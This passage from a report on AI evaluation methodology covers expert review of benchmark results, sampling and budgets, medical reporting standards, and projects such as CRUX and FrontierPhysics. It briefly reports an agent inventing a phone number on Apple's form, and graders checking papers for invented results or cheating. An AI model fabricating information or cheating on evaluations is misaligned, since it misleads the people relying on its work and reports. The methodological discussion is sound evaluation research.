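Cochran's complaint is most convincing for comparisons between models. Suppose a second model succeeds on 75% of checkable tasks, compared with the first model's 60%. Without assumptions, the second model could be anywhere from 65.5 points worse overall to 74.5 points better. If both models have the same ratio of success on uncheckable tasks to success on checkable ones, between 0.5 and 0.9, the second leads by 10 to 14 points. If each can have a different ratio in that range, the second could be anywhere from 7 points behind to 31 ahead. Ratios probably differ between models, as the contrast between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's own work suggests.

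## A procedure for evaluators

An evaluator could combine the methods of epidemiology and survey statistics in one procedure:

1. State the claim and its target task population, for example everything that a town's planning department did last year.
2. Take a random sample of those tasks and grade each one by what it takes to mark the result: a program, a written list of criteria, or an expert's overall judgement. Grade the benchmark's tasks in the same way, to find out which kinds of work it lacks.
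3. Run the model on the benchmark, and on real tasks of any kind that the benchmark lacks. Report success separately for each grade, and weight the results to match the real work.
4. Send experts a random sample of the attempts that the grader passed, the attempts that it failed, and the hard-to-check results.
5. Mix in human work on similar tasks, without telling the experts who did what.
6. Publish the raw score, the corrected score and the range of results under other reasonable assumptions together.

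The evaluator starts with the claim because it determines which tasks to sample. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel (2025) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic launched with a GPQA score of 87% under the heading of graduate-level reasoning. One reader might conclude that the model can write a research paper, and another that it can help with school homework. These claims need different evidence, and Reuel doubts that 448 multiple-choice questions in three sciences support even the claim of graduate-level reasoning.

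Experts should review human work alongside the model's, because they reject a lot of human work too. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same set of papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. Without human papers in the same batch, evaluators couldn't tell how much of a model's rejection rate was due to the model.

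Hiding who did the work is hard because AI writing is often recognisable. Evaluators could remove names, put everything in the same format and ask each expert to guess whether a person or a model did the work. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the review wasn't really blind, and the evaluator should report that.

### Dividing the review budget

Suppose 30% of the target work is checkable, and one expert needs an hour to review a checkable result. A hard-to-check result costs four hours, because two experts spend two hours each on it. Neyman's allocation rule, extended to unequal costs, is:

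reviews of one kind of task ∝ *W* × *S* / √(cost of one review)

*W* is that kind's share of the work, and *S* is the standard deviation of the verdicts. If *S* is the same for both kinds, the rule gives 0.3/√1, or 0.30, for checkable tasks and 0.7/√4, or 0.35, for hard-to-check ones. Out of 100 reviews, 46 should therefore go to checkable results and 54 to hard-to-check ones, taking 262 hours in total.

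The standard error of the overall success rate is:

standard error = √(0.3² × *S*² / *n*₁ + 0.7² × *S*² / *n*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of checkable and hard-to-check reviews. The table uses the largest possible *S* for a yes-or-no verdict, 0.5, and compares three ways to spend the same 262 hours.

| Checkable reviews | Hard-to-check reviews | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | 20 | 7.9 points |
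| 46 | 54 | 5.3 points |
| 26 | 59 | 5.4 points |

Dividing the reviews in proportion to the work, as in the last row, does almost as well as the best split, so an evaluator doesn't need to know precisely how long each kind of review takes. Devoting most of the reviews to checkable results because they are quick to review does much worse.

The 46 reviews of checkable tasks also have to cover both passes and failures. If the grader passes 80% of attempts, and 30% of its passes and 25% of its failures are wrong, the same rule gives 37 reviews of passes and 9 of failures.

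This budget is enough to estimate overall success but not the difference between the two kinds of task. The best split for measuring the difference is 86 reviews of checkable tasks and 44 of hard-to-check ones, which still gives a standard error of 9.3 points. A measured difference of 20 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 38 points.

### A worked result

Suppose, as in the example used to derive the formula, that the grader passes 80% of the benchmark's attempts but the reviews show that only 60% are acceptable. The two experts both accept 16 of the 54 hard-to-check results, both reject 27, and disagree about 11. Counting each disagreement as half a success gives a success rate of 40% for hard-to-check work, so overall success is again 46%.

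The evaluator then varies the assumptions. Counting all 11 disputed results as failures lowers the overall figure to 39%, and counting them all as successes raises it to 53%. Also varying the checkable share of the work from 20% to 40% widens the range to 36–54%.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw benchmark score | 80% |
| Corrected success rate | 46% (95% confidence interval 36% to 56%) |
| Range under other assumptions | 36% to 54% |
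| Range with sampling error included | 26% to 64% |

The last range is wide, but the raw score falls outside it. If evaluators also publish the raw score, readers who reject the correction can apply their own.

Suppose the experts also spent another 120 hours reviewing 30 pieces of human work on hard-to-check tasks and accepted 21 of them, or 70%. Dividing the model's 40% by this rate, as METR did with software patches, gives 57%. But with only 30 pieces, the human rate could be anywhere from 52% to 83%, which would put the quotient between 48% and 77%. Reporting the two acceptance rates side by side is better than reporting only the quotient.

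### Medicine's rules for such studies

Medical researchers use one set of rules for judging accuracy studies and another for writing them up. Reviewers judge a study with *QUADAS-2* (2011), which covers four areas: how patients were selected, how the test was carried out, what reference standard was used, and which patients received which procedure and when. *The Quality assessment of diagnostic accuracy studies* (Wright, 2015) reproduces the form. For each area, the reviewer answers a set of questions with yes, no or unclear, then rates the risk of bias as low, high or unclear. For the first three areas, the reviewer also rates how well the study matches the question under review.

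A successor, QUADAS-3, appeared in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers now begin by defining the ideal study for their question, and they rate each accuracy figure separately instead of the study as a whole. Both ideas would suit benchmarks. In the ideal evaluation, independent experts would judge every result on a random sample of the target work, and an evaluator could list each way a benchmark departs from this ideal. Separate ratings would help because a benchmark might have a sound grader for its coding tasks and a poor one for its legal tasks.

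*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a revision of a 2003 version, lists 30 items for authors to report in diagnostic accuracy studies. They include the test's intended use, the planned sample size and the reason for it, and how the researchers handled missing or unclear results. Authors should also give a table of test results against the reference standard.

The table below turns the most relevant of these rules into questions for a benchmark report.

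| Source | In a study of a diagnostic test | In a benchmark report |
|---|---|---|
| QUADAS-2 | Did researchers enrol patients consecutively or at random? | Did designers draw tasks at random from a list of real work? If not, how did they choose them? |
| QUADAS-2 | Did they avoid recruiting sick and healthy people separately? | Did designers choose tasks without looking at which ones models pass? |
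| QUADAS-2 | Did they avoid excluding patients inappropriately? | How many tasks did designers drop because no program could mark them? |
| QUADAS-2 | Does the reference standard usually give the right diagnosis? | How often do experts overturn the grader's passes, and how often its failures? |
| QUADAS-2 | Did assessors apply it without knowing the test result? | Did experts know the grader's verdict, or whether a model had done the work? |
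| QUADAS-2 | Did every patient receive the reference standard? | Which results did experts review, and who selected them? |
| STARD | What is the test for? | What claim does the score support, and about which work? |
| STARD | How did researchers handle missing and unclear results? | How did evaluators count crashes, refusals, cheating and disputed verdicts? |
| STARD | How do test results compare with diagnoses, patient by patient? | How many attempts did the grader and the experts both pass, how many did only one of them pass, and how many did neither? |

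### Whether such rules change practice

Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations in which medical studies published after the 2003 list reported an average of only 1.4 more items than earlier studies did.

Requiring the checklist helped a little more. The journal *Radiology* made it mandatory in February 2016. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2023) compared 39 studies published in the journal in 2015 with 27 from 2019. The median number of items reported rose from 18.0 to 19.5 out of 29. The study had no comparison journal, so some of the rise may have happened without the requirement.

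| Item | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram showing what happened to each group of patients | 38% | 96% |
| How researchers sampled the patients | 56% | 93% |
| Whether assessors of the reference standard knew the test result | 26% | 37% |
| How researchers handled missing data | 31% | 22% |
| Table of test results against the reference standard | 5% | 11% |

Almost all authors included a diagram, which is easy to add to a finished paper. Hardly any published the table of results that other researchers need to recalculate a test's accuracy. A benchmark organiser who adopts such rules should therefore refuse any submission that lacks the equivalent table, instead of counting how many items the submission satisfies.

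Voluntary rules are easy to ignore. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that only five of 74 studies of bedside ultrasound mentioned following STARD. Full reporting also doesn't guarantee that a study is sound. *Non-coding RNAs as diagnostic biomarkers for preeclampsia*, a review of blood markers for a complication of pregnancy, rated 39 of 40 studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias in patient selection. Most had recruited sick and healthy women separately or hadn't enrolled patients consecutively.

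One encouraging result comes from CVE-Bench, a test of whether AI agents can break into websites. Zhu and colleagues applied their own checklist to it while its developers were still working on it. The grader counted one kind of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never run it. Correcting the faults that the checklist revealed reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points. This is only one benchmark, but using the checklist changed the measurement as well as its description.

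### Existing proposals in AI evaluation

Several groups already recommend parts of this procedure. Zhu and colleagues' checklist covers whether a task requires the intended skill, whether the grader recognises success, and what developers report. Eight of the ten benchmarks they assessed did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design, and none met every reporting criterion. Where a flaw is unavoidable, they recommend estimating its effect from a sample, which is the purpose of the expert reviews in this procedure. BetterBench, by Reuel and colleagues, lists 46 good practices and reports that almost no benchmark lets readers tell a real difference between models from noise. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) directs designers to guidance from the AI company Hugging Face on choosing a claim, checking the grader and reporting uncertainty.

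Defining a target task population takes more information than these lists provide, because developers can specify precisely which skill they are testing without knowing how much of anyone's work requires it.

*FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of complete physics research projects, already combines three kinds of marking. A program compares the agent's numerical results with reference values. Another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, then grades the paper against a rubric, and also reads the code and the record of the first agent's work because the paper may not show invented results or cheating. The developers then compare these grades with an expert audit. If experts audit a random sample, and the developers publish how many grades the experts agreed and disagreed with, other people can use those counts to correct the scores.

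CRUX, a collaboration of 17 researchers, instead tests agents on a few long tasks in real settings. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) describes its first experiment, in which an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a simple breathing-exercise app and got it into Apple's App Store. People had to help the agent once, when it couldn't find a password they had already given it, and it invented a phone number for Apple's form. CRUX aims to find out what agents can do under favourable conditions, so evaluators step in when something incidental, such as a CAPTCHA, blocks the agent. Kapoor and colleagues accept that one or two runs can't measure average performance or rank models.

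The collaboration's later work on AI research is closer to the procedure. Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. They tested two papers this way, giving each agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both submissions, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent.

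Two failures in two attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 78%. The very low scores are stronger evidence than the number of failures. So is a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had similar problems. But the graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way.

The agents had an AI reviewer assess their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. This agrees with the authors' verdicts, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the reviewer may simply reject everything. They could have begun to find out whether it recognises good research by having it review the original human papers too. Outside experts could also review the human and AI papers blind, though they would know less about the question than people who had spent months on it.

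### Forecasting work and setting safety thresholds

The right correction depends on what the score is for. An economist who wants to know how much of a country's work AI could do needs average success across all of that work, including tasks that are hard to check. In the worked example, that figure is 46%.

The coverage correction would be a mistake when a safety threshold depends on a single checkable skill. Suppose a company's policy requires extra safeguards once a model can break into more than half of a set of test websites, and the model breaks into 60% of them. If the model does acceptable work on 40% of hard-to-check office tasks, its average over all the office's work is again 46%. That figure would put the model below the threshold, even though someone using it to attack websites doesn't need it to write good planning reports.

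The grading correction still applies, because a test of hacking skill can have a faulty grader, as CVE-Bench did. Evaluators should spend more of their reviews on attempts graded as failures than a forecaster would, since missing a successful attack could leave a dangerous model without safeguards.

The success rate on a single attempt may also understate the danger. Attackers can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, so they can keep trying until one does. If a model succeeds 20% of the time and each attempt is independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The real chance is probably lower, because a model that fails once may well fail again for the same reason. Evaluators can measure this chance directly by giving the model ten attempts.

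A single success can therefore matter a great deal for safety even if it adds very little to a forecast. Developing and submitting the CRUX agent's app cost about $25. Most of the roughly $1,000 total was spent on checking whether Apple had approved it. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before publishing, because spammers might soon submit thousands of apps this way. But an economist could conclude almost nothing from the same app about AI's average success in software companies.

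Some safety thresholds depend on hard-to-check work. A company that wants to know whether a model could automate AI research can't rely on engineering tests alone, since the agents in the shadow evaluations managed the engineering but failed at the research. The company should include the coverage correction in its estimate but focus mainly on the upper end of the range. If the threshold is 50% and the range is 36% to 54%, the model may already have crossed it.

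### Cost, gaming and late results

The reviews in the worked example, including those of human work, take 382 hours, or about $38,000 at $100 an hour. That is far less than the million dollars or more it could cost to have people attempt 50 new 32-hour tasks, but still too much for many academic groups. A smaller audit can still detect large errors. One with 12 checkable reviews and 13 hard-to-check ones takes 64 hours and has a standard error of about 10.6 points, which is enough to show that a score of 80% is much too high when the true figure is 46%.

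The hours required rise steeply when each review takes days, as it did for the CRUX papers. If reviewing a hard-to-check task takes 16 hours instead of four, about 262 hours covers only 25 reviews of checkable tasks and 15 of hard-to-check ones, and the standard error is 9.5 points.

Epoch AI suggests relying on people who already judge one another's work. For example, the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions. Law reviews and writing contests could judge AI submissions in a similar way. This would save money, but Kirgis and colleagues warn that a developer can cheaply submit many AI-written papers to conferences and mention only those that were accepted. Existing judges' decisions are therefore good evidence only if the developer announces every submission in advance.

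Companies could manipulate the corrections in the same way. If a company commissions five independent audits, each with a standard error of 5 points, and publishes only the best, the published result will be about 6 points too high on average. It could also choose the definition of the target work that most favors its model. Evaluators can limit both problems by registering the claim, the task weights and the sampling rule before they run the model, and by having an outsider draw the sample after the model's work is finished. STARD includes registration for a similar reason, but only 19% of the *Radiology* studies from 2019 gave a registration number.

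Registration can't prevent a company from training a model to impress reviewers with polished work that has serious flaws. Rechecking some accepted work after people have used it would reveal some of these flaws, though only after a delay.

Delay is itself a serious problem. Kirgis and colleagues published their results for Claude Opus 4.8 on August 10, 2026, and planned to test newer models, including Claude Fable 5. By November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. Benchmarks can also go out of date. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, no longer worked because the websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points.

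Evaluators can save time by recruiting experts and choosing tasks before a model is available. Five experts working full time could then complete the 382 hours of work in about two weeks, which is how long METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5. When an outcome takes longer to establish, evaluators can publish a wide range at first and narrow it as verdicts arrive.

Late audit results still help estimate the ratio of success on hard-to-check tasks to success on checkable ones. An evaluator who assumes that this ratio lies between 0.5 and 0.9 is currently guessing. After audits of five or six successive models, the evaluator could base the range for the next model on how the ratio had varied across them.
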